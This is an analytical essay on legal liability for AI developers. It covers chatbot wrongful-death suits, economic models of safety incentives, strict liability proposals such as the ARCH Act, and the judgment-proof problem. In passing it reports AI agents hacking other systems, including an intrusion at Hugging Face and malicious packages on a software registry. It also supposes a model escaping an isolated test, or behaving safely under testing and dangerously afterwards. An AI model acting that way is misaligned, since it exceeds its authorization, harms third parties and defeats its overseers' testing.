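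Plaintiffs often ask for this kind of change. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, want restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until someone independently verifies its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Those restrictions might save other children, but they would do nothing to stop an adult from using ChatGPT to make a weapon.

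Narrow fixes could even increase catastrophic risk if they took effort away from preventing disasters. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, both economists, explained how this can happen in a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks. Suppose a school wants its teachers to raise test scores and encourage curiosity, but can measure only the scores. Without a bonus, a teacher will spend time on each task until another hour no longer seems worth the effort. A bonus for higher scores makes an extra hour of test practice more rewarding, and a teacher whose day is already full will take that hour from the time spent on curiosity. The bonus may therefore leave the pupils worse off, and the school might do better to pay a flat salary.

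For an AI developer, avoiding damages is the equivalent of the bonus. Chatbot injuries are common enough that courts deal with them regularly, but a developer that neglects catastrophic risk will usually face no suit over it because no disaster occurs.

A simplified version of the model shows when this would be a problem. Let c be the developer's effort on consumer safety and k its effort on preventing catastrophes. Each unit of effort on consumer safety is worth a to the developer, and each unit on catastrophes is worth b. These values include avoided damages, the company's reputation and its managers' own concern about the harm. Suppose that the total cost of effort is:

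½c² + ½k² + gck

The first two terms mean that each task gets more expensive as the developer does more of it. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how one task affects the other. It is positive if the two compete for the same staff and computing time, and negative if work on one makes the other cheaper, as a shared monitoring system might. The developer increases its effort on each task until the cost of one more unit equals its value, so a = c + gk and b = k + gc. Solving these equations for k gives:

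k = (b − ga) / (1 − g²)

More consumer suits raise a. If g is positive, k then falls, and if g is negative, k rises. With b fixed at 4, raising a from 4 to 6 has these effects:

| How the tasks interact | Catastrophe effort before (a = 4) | Catastrophe effort after (a = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| They are independent (g = 0) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| They share tools (g = −0.5) | 8.0 | 9.3 |

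The figures are invented, but they show why people who agree that suits affect companies can still disagree about catastrophes. People who think mainly of shared monitoring and testing assume g is negative, while those who think of an overworked safety team assume it is positive. Precedent affects b instead. If chatbot cases made it easier for disaster victims to win, b would rise, and this could outweigh some competition for staff.

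Unlike a teacher, a company can hire more people. Over several years, a developer facing many suits could expand its safety team without neglecting other work. But in the weeks before a release, experienced testers, computing time and executives' attention are all scarce, so g is probably positive, meaning that work on everyday harms would leave less time and computing for work on catastrophic risk.

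Some plaintiffs believe OpenAI already has stronger safeguards where it faces more legal exposure. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication, makes a similar comparison. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's public rulebook for its models treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority.

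Publishers and authors had been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2023, so the pattern fits the multitask model. Another, more innocent explanation is that copied text is easier to define than harmful medical advice. Lawsuits can't be the only influence on the rulebook, because OpenAI also forbids its models to give instructions for biological weapons, and it adopted that rule without a suit over an attack.

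### What changed after the teenagers' deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The same day, the company announced that it would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide hotline, notify users after an hour of chatting, and reduce minors' exposure to sensitive content. It gave teenagers a separate, more restricted model that December. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters and introduced age checks. It also promised to fund a nonprofit safety laboratory, but one focused on AI entertainment.

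In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case before trial, and they also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) noted that the court filings did not disclose the terms. Other courts therefore got no verdict to consider from the case, and other companies got no public figure for what such a death might cost them.

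OpenAI also responded quickly when the Raines sued it in August 2025, publishing a post that day about planned improvements to its blocking of harmful content and its links to emergency services. In September it introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. In October it said it had worked with clinicians to improve its model's answers to people in crisis, and would add emotional reliance and more kinds of mental health emergency to its standard tests before release. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to teenagers. In February it withdrew GPT-4o, the model at the center of many of the suits, from the consumer app, citing low use as a reason.

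The Raines' case has moved more slowly. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases against OpenAI, including theirs, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). He also paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In October, Bernard and Hendrix note, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the group. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death and blames his misuse of ChatGPT. A ruling on that defense could matter to victims of a disaster, since a developer would probably blame misuse there too.

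None of the product changes dealt with weapons, hacking or loss of control. Character.AI's changes are weak evidence, because the company is not a frontier developer and its products are mainly for entertainment. OpenAI's are better evidence. Its new mental health tests came closest to addressing both everyday and catastrophic harms, because they strengthened the practice of testing models before release, but they screened for a different danger. OpenAI had already published a framework for testing models' abilities in biology and hacking in December 2023, before either family sued.

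The suits were also not the only likely cause of the changes that did happen. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, California passed a law on them the following month, and both companies faced very bad publicity. It is also hard to show that the new work on teenagers reduced work on catastrophic risk, because outsiders can't see how a developer divides its safety staff's time.

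Safety measures vary a great deal in how many kinds of harm they prevent:

| Measure | Protects chatbot users? | Reduces catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks, parental controls, hotline messages | Yes | No |
| Filters on a model's answers | Yes | Only with separate filters for weapons and hacking |
| Monitoring accounts and catching banned users who return | Yes | Yes, except for open or stolen models |
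| More time for testing, and power for safety staff to delay a release | Yes | Yes, if the tests cover dangerous abilities |
| Limits on what agents can do without approval | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data | No | Yes |
| Isolating test environments and securing model weights | Rarely | Yes |

Chatbot suits give developers little reason to adopt the last two measures. Whether they encourage the measures in the middle of the table depends on what plaintiffs argue and why they win. If a jury found OpenAI careless for lacking a reliable age check, other companies would add age checks. If it instead found that OpenAI had carelessly rushed its safety tests, as the attorneys general allege, other companies would have a reason to test for longer. The second verdict would reduce catastrophic risk much more, even if the injury and the damages were the same.

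### Whether suits made other products safer

Drawing on evidence from older industries, Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability often does little to make widely sold products safer, because customers avoid products they believe to be dangerous and regulators already set standards. Suits are also expensive, with the two sides together spending more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive.

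Polinsky and Shavell rely mainly on studies of three industries in which lawsuits increased sharply. In the first, small private aircraft manufacturing, the annual cost of product liability claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Robert Martin found that the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly from 1970 to 1989, when the makers were strictly liable, than from 1950 to 1969, when they were not. Richard Manning studied the vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus. Its makers faced an average of two suits a year in 1978–1980 and 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

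John Graham looked for an effect of liability on motor vehicle deaths between 1950 and 1988 and found none that he could distinguish from chance. He also examined five safety problems in detail, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. Manufacturers had acted mainly to protect their reputations and satisfy regulators. Graham concluded that the improvements in all five cases would eventually have happened without liability, but that suits might have made some happen sooner.

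These studies are weaker evidence than they appear, because aircraft, roads and regulations all changed while lawsuits were increasing, and nobody knows what the accident rates would have been without the suits. Falling accident rates also tend to level off once manufacturers have made the easiest improvements. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Zipursky and Goldberg, 2010) replied that Polinsky and Shavell had come "nowhere near" proving their case and had ignored other benefits of letting injured people sue. Polinsky and Shavell defended their position in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010). Their critics are right that failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none, but an effect large enough to transform safety should have been visible when suits against vaccine makers rose a hundredfold.

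A later study had a better design but addressed a different question. In 1994 Congress exempted makers of small aircraft from product liability claims over planes more than 18 years old. The exemption applied to about 65% of the fleet immediately and to other planes as they turned 18. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 to see what happened when owners could no longer sue the manufacturer.

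Tabarrok (2013), in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, estimates that accidents became about 13.6% less likely after planes were exempted from manufacturer liability. Owners flew exempt planes less often, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. Manufacturers had designed the planes decades earlier and could do little to change them, so Helland and Tabarrok could isolate the behavior of owners and pilots. The result therefore doesn't mean that liability made manufacturers careless.

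The finding could apply to businesses that use AI agents. A company that expected the developer to pay for any damage might give an agent more access to its systems and check its work less carefully. The finding is much less relevant to people who die in a pandemic, because they could not have protected themselves by using a model less.

Liability can also affect safety by changing which products people buy. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft to rising liability costs. Owners kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000, and some people turned to homebuilt planes, which were more dangerous still. If suits made the leading chatbots expensive or very restrictive, some users might switch to open models with weaker safeguards. But older AI models are usually less capable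 than new ones, so keeping people on them might reduce catastrophic risk, even if their safeguards were worse.

The three industries in Polinsky and Shavell's review also had much stronger regulators than AI developers have. Aircraft designs need federal certification, but chatbots need no equivalent approval. Suits therefore have more room to improve chatbots than they had to improve planes. But none of these studies tested whether suits over common injuries also prevented rare disasters of a different kind.

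Polinsky and Shavell are less skeptical of liability when a company injures people who are not its customers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill or homeowners injured by an explosion at a chemical plant. Such victims can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be in the same position. This is a good argument for letting them sue the developer directly, but it gives little reason to expect suits by chatbot users to protect them.

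## Strict and heightened liability for frontier developers

Under the AI LEAD Act, third parties injured in a disaster could sue the developer, but they would have to prove that it had been careless, broken a promise or sold a defective product. Several newer proposals deal specifically with frontier models or autonomous agents. The most far-reaching would remove that burden of proof by holding frontier AI developers strictly liable for the harm they cause, as the law does for people who use dynamite.

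### Abnormally dangerous activities

The rule for dynamite grew out of *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through disused shafts and flooded a neighbor's mine. The mill owner had to pay for the damage, although he had not been careless himself. American courts later applied the same idea to blasting and storing explosives.

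Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* gives the modern test for an abnormally dangerous activity. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Anyone who carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the physical harm that results. The *Restatement* is a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts don't have to follow it, but they often do.

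Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models meets this test. A risk can be highly significant because harm is likely or because the harm would be enormous. In the running example, a release with the precaution still carries a 0.1% chance of a loss equivalent to 100,000 deaths, or 100 expected deaths. Nobody yet knows how to train a model whose behavior is fully predictable, so care can lower this risk but not remove it. But the figures are invented, and a court would have to estimate the real ones from forecasts and laboratory tests, whereas the judges who made blasters strictly liable had a long record of damaged houses and injured neighbors.

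A judge might also think negligence law is enough. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railroad wanted the shipper of a toxic chemical to pay for cleaning up a tank car leak near Chicago, without proof of negligence. Judge Richard Posner refused, reasoning that such leaks result from carelessness with the car, so the threat of a negligence suit should prevent them. A developer could make the same argument about an agent that escapes from a badly isolated test. The argument is weaker for a model that behaves safely in every test and dangerously afterwards, because careful inspection would not have caught the problem.

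Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on which activity the court looks at. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models. The small number of developers seems to favor Weil, since blasting is also done by few people. However, the commentary on section 20 treats supplying electricity and gas as common usage even though few companies do it, because the wires and pipes reach nearly every home. Developers would say that their models are now almost as widespread.

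Even if frontier AI met the test, a court might attribute the dangerous activity to the customer. In *Martin v. Harrington & Richardson* (1984), a federal appeals court refused to hold a handgun maker strictly liable for a shooting because the danger came from using the gun, not from making or selling it. A model whose weights the developer has published is much like the handgun, but one the developer runs on its own computers is more like blasting, so Weil's argument is strongest for internal tests.

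The doctrine also has limits that would matter after a disaster. It covers only physical harm, so it would not help people who only lost wages in a blackout. It also covers only the kinds of harm that make the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), Washington's highest court held that a blaster was not strictly liable when the noise frightened mother minks into killing their young. By the same reasoning, a developer would not be strictly liable for every chatbot answer that damaged someone's reputation.

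Courts could adopt Weil's position without legislation, but they would probably do so only after a disaster led to a lawsuit. Until then, developers would have to guess how judges would rule, while a statute could settle the question in advance.

### How strict liability affects the amount of activity

Under strict liability, but not under negligence, a company pays for accidents it causes despite being careful, so the choice of rule also affects how much of an activity it carries on. Shavell worked out the consequences in a 1980 article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*.

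Let s be the amount of the activity and b(s) its total benefit. Each unit requires spending x on care and causes expected harm of p(x)h. Society does best by maximizing:

b(s) − s[x + p(x)h]

Another unit is therefore worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds x + p(x)h. A company pays both x and p(x)h under strict liability, so it stops when another unit is no longer worthwhile, but under negligence a careful company pays only x and so does too much. Courts could in principle correct this by asking whether the company should have done less, but they would need to know how much each additional unit was worth, and they rarely try.

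For a frontier developer, a unit might be one model release. Suppose the developer in the running example is considering four releases, each with the same risk and the same $300 million precaution. Their values to the developer, after ordinary costs, are invented:

| Release | Value to developer | Cost to a careful developer, negligence | Cost to a careful developer, strict liability | Goes ahead under negligence? | Goes ahead under strict liability? |
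|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5 billion | $300 million | $1.3 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $2 billion | $300 million | $1.3 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Third | $1 billion | $300 million | $1.3 billion | Yes | No |
| Fourth | $500 million | $300 million | $1.3 billion | Yes | No |

The developer takes every precaution under both rules, but it makes four releases under negligence and two under strict liability. If nobody else benefits from the models, society gains $3.3 billion from four releases and $4.4 billion from two, after subtracting the expected harm. The last two releases therefore cause $1.1 billion more in expected harm than they produce in benefits, despite the precautions.

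The same logic applies to training runs and internal use of a model. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to delay a release while it looks for a better safeguard, since each reduction in the remaining risk saves it money. Under negligence, inventing a new safeguard may even hurt the developer, because a court could later treat the safeguard as the standard the developer has to meet.

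Shavell also found that no simple liability rule makes both injurers and victims choose the right amount of activity. Under strict liability, potential victims expect compensation, so they have less reason to limit their exposure to the danger. Like the moral hazard among aircraft owners, this problem matters more for businesses that use AI agents than for victims of a pandemic.

### What removing proof of fault would change

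The comparison so far assumes that courts make no mistakes. But victims of a disaster might rarely be able to prove carelessness, because most of the evidence is in the developer's files and experts would disagree about what was reasonable.

Suppose, therefore, that courts find a careless developer negligent only one time in ten. Under strict liability, suppose that victims win three times in four, failing in the remaining cases because they can't prove that the model caused the harm. If the developer can pay whatever a court awards, its expected costs are:

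| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving in expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, victims win 1 in 10 | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| Strict liability, victims win 3 in 4 | $1.5 billion | $750 million | $750 million |

The precaution costs $300 million, so the developer skips it under negligence and takes it under strict liability.

This result depends on how much more likely victims are to win under strict liability than under negligence. If they were equally likely to win under either rule, negligence would give the developer twice as much reason to take this precaution, since taking it would end its liability completely. Strict liability gives the stronger incentive here only if it makes victims more than twice as likely to win. That is plausible for a new kind of safeguard whose value experts dispute, but less so if the developer ignored a precaution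 that all its competitors had taken.

Courts can also wrongly find a careful developer negligent. If they did so one time in twenty, the developer would expect to pay $50 million even with the precaution, and its saving would fall from $200 million to $150 million.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced this bill on October 1, 2026, the day after Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue agents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) described Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability. At the hearing, Hawley himself compared developers to the maker of a "faulty product", and the bill as reported would not impose strict liability.

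It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law fits agents badly. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by a law firm, explains that it prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorization, while a company whose agent breaks in may have had no idea what the agent was doing. According to MeriTalk, the bill would deal with this by setting different standards for two groups:

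- Operators, the people or businesses that run an agent, would be liable if they knowingly ran one that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An agent has no legal state of mind, so a court would probably ask whether the operator was reckless. That would fit Hawley's op-ed outlining the bill, in which he wrote that users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk. The standard for developers is lower and much closer to negligence. The phrase "had reason to know" means a developer can't protect itself by declining to test for hacking ability. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, a frontier developer could hardly claim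 ignorance. Dickinson Wright says OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities.

The harder dispute would be over "reasonable safeguards". In the running example, the precaution would be unprofitable if the chance of proving the safeguards inadequate were one in ten. If the bill raised that chance to one in five, the precaution would save the developer $400 million, so the developer would take it. A fault-based law can therefore still deter if it makes fault much easier to prove. Federal investigators could help prove fault by obtaining internal records, although a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

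The existing statute already lets victims sue if they have at least $5,000 in losses, and it counts revenue lost to a service interruption. That would help a company like Hugging Face, which probably could not sue under the AI LEAD Act. But the statute bars suits over the negligent design of software, and developers would rely on that exclusion unless the new bill overrode it.

Attorneys general could also sue to block hacking offenses, including attempts and conspiracies, according to MeriTalk. Such a suit could come before any harm occurred. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time", a threat that might influence an executive more than damages the company would pay.

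The bill would cover a cyberattack on a power grid or a model escaping by breaking into other computers, as long as the incident involved hacking. It would not cover the third disaster that recurs in federal proposals, a chatbot helping a customer make a pathogen.

### The CLAIM Act draft

On October 7, 2026, Representative Trahan, a member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The bill would hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents, according to the title of her release, carried by Targeted News Service. It is meant to make it easier for people harmed by emerging AI systems to claim damages, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

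"Easier" could mean two things. A law might confirm that someone with no relationship to the developer can sue, but still require them to prove carelessness. That would help a company hacked by someone else's agent get into court, but the developer in the running example would still skip the precaution if the company had only a one-in-ten chance of proving its case. Or a law might make the developer liable for its agent's conduct whether or not it had been careless, much as employers are usually liable for what their employees do at work, even if they chose and supervised them carefully. That rule would be close to strict liability. It would not obviously cover a chatbot that advised a terrorist, because the terrorist would carry out the attack.

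### The ARCH Act

The clearest proposal for strict liability is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to apply the Restatement's test. A developer would be strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model". It could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful, that the model had no defect or that the model had acted on its own.

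Harm counts as catastrophic if it results in any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The bill counts deaths and injuries from a single event or added up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, and property damage can also accumulate over twelve months. The bill is therefore broader than its title suggests. If victims could prove that a company's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in a year, strict liability would apply even though no single incident was a disaster. The company might not know which liability rule applied to the first death until the hundredth occurred. The infrastructure threshold has no figure, so courts would have to decide when a power cut was significant.

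A company is a frontier developer only if it has used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run. Its model must also be able to perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and to cause harm on this scale. Companies that control a developer's day-to-day decisions about its models are also covered, but passive investors are not.

Several frontier developers may have contributed to one model. The ARCH Act calls them the chain of development, which includes those that built the original model, substantially improved it or released its weights. Victims could collect full damages from any of them, and the developer that paid could then recover a share from the others according to how far each had caused the harm. The attacker is not part of this chain, so the ARCH Act seems to leave the developers owing all the damages. The AI LEAD Act might let a jury attribute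 most of the harm to a terrorist and reduce the developer's share.

The bill would exempt deployers, resellers, cloud providers, universities, end users and firms that build products on top of a model, unless they belonged to the same group as a frontier developer. The exemption covers only claims under this bill, so a business that deployed an agent carelessly could still face an ordinary negligence suit. The bill would also void any contract that made someone else reimburse a frontier developer for damages under it. If a customer had to cover those damages, the developer would have little financial reason to prevent the harm. Dickinson Wright describes a large provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

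Under a separate rule for published weights, a developer that releases them is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years, whoever deploys or modifies the model. The limits on time and foreseeability do not apply to other models. A victim might argue that the general rule also covers open models, which would make those limits pointless, but a court would more likely apply the clause specific to published weights.

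The bill handles all three disasters discussed under the AI LEAD Act better than that Act does. It doesn't require a sale, so it covers a model that escapes during an internal test. It also covers a stolen model, because the company that trained the model is in the chain of development even if it never released the weights. Victims of the pathogen attack would not need to identify a better filter. However, the intrusion at Hugging Face probably would not have met the bill's thresholds.

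The text lets anyone who suffers catastrophic harm sue, but does not list the losses they can recover. A court would have to decide, for example, whether a factory could recover the value of a month's production lost in a blackout.

The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a less demanding bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), under which liability depends on whether the model was defective. According to the institute's summary (2026), developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable, each for a share based on its contribution to the harm. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that it wanted the stronger ARCH Act because victims can't prove a defect when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

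| Proposal | Who could have to pay | Proof of fault? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Those who run agents | Yes: knowledge and recklessness |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Agent developers | Yes: reason to know of hacking ability, and inadequate safeguards |
| CLAIM Act draft | AI developers | Unclear |
| Frontier AI Products Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | No, but the model must be defective |
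| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | No, and no defect needed |

The last two are not federal bills. But the ARCH Act, if a state passed it, would apply whenever a resident suffered catastrophic harm or the model was available in the state. Since the leading chatbots are available almost everywhere, one large state that passed the act might in effect set the rule for every frontier developer, unless the courts or Congress stopped it.

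### Objections to strict liability

Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove causation. The victims of a biological attack, for example, would have to show that the attacker could not have done as much damage without the model. Even an attack by an AI agent can be hard to trace. When hundreds of malicious packages appeared on the RubyGems software registry in May 2026, independent researchers linked them to OpenAI's agents partly because some had "oai" in their names, according to Dickinson Wright. OpenAI said it was investigating.

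The ARCH Act does little to help victims prove causation. It does not presume that a model caused the harm if, for example, the developer failed to keep its logs. It also joins only the companies that contributed to one model, so it wouldn't help victims who could not tell which of two rival chatbots gave the attacker the decisive advice. Supporters can rightly answer that victims are still better off if they don't also have to prove fault, but the advantage may not be large enough to change the developer's decision. If courts rejected two-thirds of otherwise successful claims because an attacker had intervened, the victims' success rate in the running example would fall from 75% to 25%. The precaution would then save the developer only $250 million, so the developer would not take it.

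Another objection is that developers should not have to pay for crimes they did not commit. The White House takes this view in its legislative framework, which proposes that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability, according to The Fulcrum. The misuse rule would shield developers from liability for the pathogen and power grid attacks, but probably not for an escape from an internal test, which involves no third party.

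Blaming the criminal does little to prevent the crime, because a terrorist who is willing to die or go to prison will not worry about damages and could not pay them. The developer, however, can add filters, monitor accounts and guard its model's weights. In a statement to senators, LawAI, a legal research organization, warned that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI, but also that liability might penalize the wrong actors.

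Explosives law offers a precedent for holding developers liable. In 1973, thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and set off a charge to hide the theft, damaging buildings over a wide area. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies that kept the explosives strictly liable despite the crime, because the risk of an explosion was what made storing them hazardous. A stolen model that shut down a power grid would be a close parallel. A chatbot that gives an attacker information is a weaker one, since the attacker still has to make the weapon.

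An exemption for misuse would greatly weaken the incentive in the running example. If misuse accounted for more than 60% of the risk that the precaution removes, exempting it would reduce the developer's saving from $750 million to less than $300 million, and the developer would skip the precaution. A narrower exemption might protect only developers that had taken specified safeguards against misuse. That would be fairer to careful developers, but it would revive the dispute over what counts as careful.

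Others can also prevent attacks, such as a synthetic DNA seller that checks its customers. The ARCH Act would keep the seller liable for its own negligence, but victims would have less reason to sue the seller if they could collect full damages from a rich developer. Making developers pay in full therefore makes the most sense where they have the best chance of preventing the attack.

### Effects on open models, small firms and public benefits

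Strict liability might lead developers to stop publishing their models. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot ban a user, correct a fault on everyone's copy or take the model back. It would owe damages for attacks it had no way to stop, while much of the model's benefit would go to researchers and businesses that paid it nothing. Supporters could reply that developers should think harder before publishing a dangerous model precisely because they cannot withdraw it, and that the ARCH Act does not affect models below its thresholds. The Act's five-year limit also reduces the burden.

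The effect on safety would depend on whether other developers published similar models. If a US developer withheld a model and nobody else published one like it, attackers would lose a useful tool. If a foreign developer with no assets in the United States published an equally capable model, attackers could use that instead, and the public would lose the American model without becoming any safer. A developer could also avoid strict liability by publishing a dangerous model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations, unless it had derived that model from a larger one whose developer was in the chain.

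The ARCH Act helps protect smaller firms by exempting businesses that use or adapt someone else's model, but it would burden a new frontier developer much more heavily. In the running example, even a careful developer would expect to pay $750 million in damages per release. An established company expecting $5 billion from a model could accept that cost, but a newcomer expecting $500 million could not. If the newcomer's model is just as dangerous, discouraging its release may be right, since the expected harm exceeds the model's private value. However, this would reduce competition somewhat and could make the remaining companies more powerful.

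The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that developers would pay for the harm they do to strangers but could not charge for all the good they do. If a model helped scientists find a new drug, most of the benefit would go to patients, competing drug companies and later researchers. Suppose the third release in the earlier table was worth $1 billion to the developer and another $500 million to other people. Its total value of $1.5 billion would exceed its $1.3 billion cost to society, but a strictly liable developer would cancel it.

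Economists usually reply that the government should reward the benefits directly, for example through research grants or prizes. Excusing developers from paying for disasters is a poor substitute because it gives the largest hidden subsidy to the developer of the most dangerous model, even if that model does nothing for the public. A grant for drug research would go to the developer of a model that found drugs. But this reply holds only if the grants exist, and the ARCH Act does not provide any.

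## Losses larger than the developer can pay

A developer held strictly liable for a $1 trillion disaster may be unable to pay $1 trillion. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Even a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is judgment-proof if it can cause more damage than it is worth.

### How limited assets weaken the incentive

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how being unable to pay for all the harm one might cause affects precautions. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Similarly, a power company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

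Let y be the most the company can lose, and let x, p(x) and h again stand for its spending on care, the chance of an accident and the harm. A strictly liable company that can pay in full minimizes x + p(x)h, but if h is larger than y, it minimizes:

x + p(x)y

As h grows beyond y, more care becomes worthwhile for society, but the company keeps spending the same amount on care because its calculation no longer depends on h.

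To see how large the gap can become, suppose that the developer in the running example can buy safety a little at a time, and that every $300 million halves whatever chance of disaster remains. The chance is then 0.2% × 2^(−x/$300 million). The developer stops spending when another dollar of care would lower its expected payment by less than a dollar, which happens when:

p(x) = $300 million / (0.693 × the sum it could lose)

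0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A developer with twice as much to lose will accept half the chance of disaster, and one with less than about $216 billion to lose will spend nothing.

| Harm from the disaster | Best spending for society | Spending by a developer with $400 billion | Spending by a developer with $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $266 million | $266 million | $0 |
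| $1 trillion | $662 million | $266 million | $0 |
| $2 trillion | $962 million | $266 million | $0 |
| $4 trillion | $1,262 million | $266 million | $0 |

The developer with $400 billion spends 40% of the right amount when the possible harm is $1 trillion, but only 21% when it is $4 trillion.

Running out of money and escaping liability have different effects, although economists have often used the same terms for both. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose distinguishing the two. A developer that will certainly pay $200 billion toward a $1 trillion loss expects to pay 20 cents per dollar of harm. So does a developer that could pay in full but escapes liability four times out of five. If the possible loss doubled, the second developer's expected payment would double, while the first's would stay the same. Courts could in principle make up for frequent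 escapes by awarding more when victims win, but a larger award makes no difference to a company that has already lost everything.

### Strict liability and negligence with limited assets

The single $300 million precaution described earlier halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 0.2% to 0.1%. Suppose the developer has $200 billion of reachable assets, the amount victims could in practice collect from the company and its insurers.

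| Rule | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving | Does the developer spend $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, victims always win | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million | No |
| Negligence, victims can always prove carelessness | $400 million | $0 | $400 million | Yes |
| Negligence, victims can prove it 1 time in 10 | $40 million | $0 | $40 million | No |

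Taking the precaution removes only half of the developer's exposure under strict liability, but all of it under negligence. Shavell proved that, for this reason, a company begins to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. In the running example, the developer takes the precaution only if it has at least $150 billion in reachable assets under negligence, or $300 billion under strict liability.

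But Shavell assumed that courts never make mistakes in judging whether someone was careful. With $200 billion at stake, the developer takes the precaution under negligence only if victims have at least a 75% chance of proving carelessness. If courts also found careful developers negligent one time in ten, victims would need an 80% chance, which they would probably not have if the safeguard was new.

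Strict liability works better for cheap precautions that are hard for outsiders to assess. If halving the risk cost $100 million instead of $300 million, a strictly liable developer would do it to save $200 million. Under negligence, it would do so only if victims had at least a 25% chance of proving their case. So neither rule is always better at deterring a developer that can't pay in full. Negligence can lead it to take more expensive precautions, but only where courts are good at recognizing carelessness.

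Shavell also treated care as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. Victims can't later collect the money a company spends on care, so a company that expects to go bankrupt is partly spending the victims' money. This effect is small for rare disasters. In the running example, a strictly liable developer that takes the precaution has a 0.1% chance of losing everything, so the effect reduces the precaution's real cost by only $300,000.

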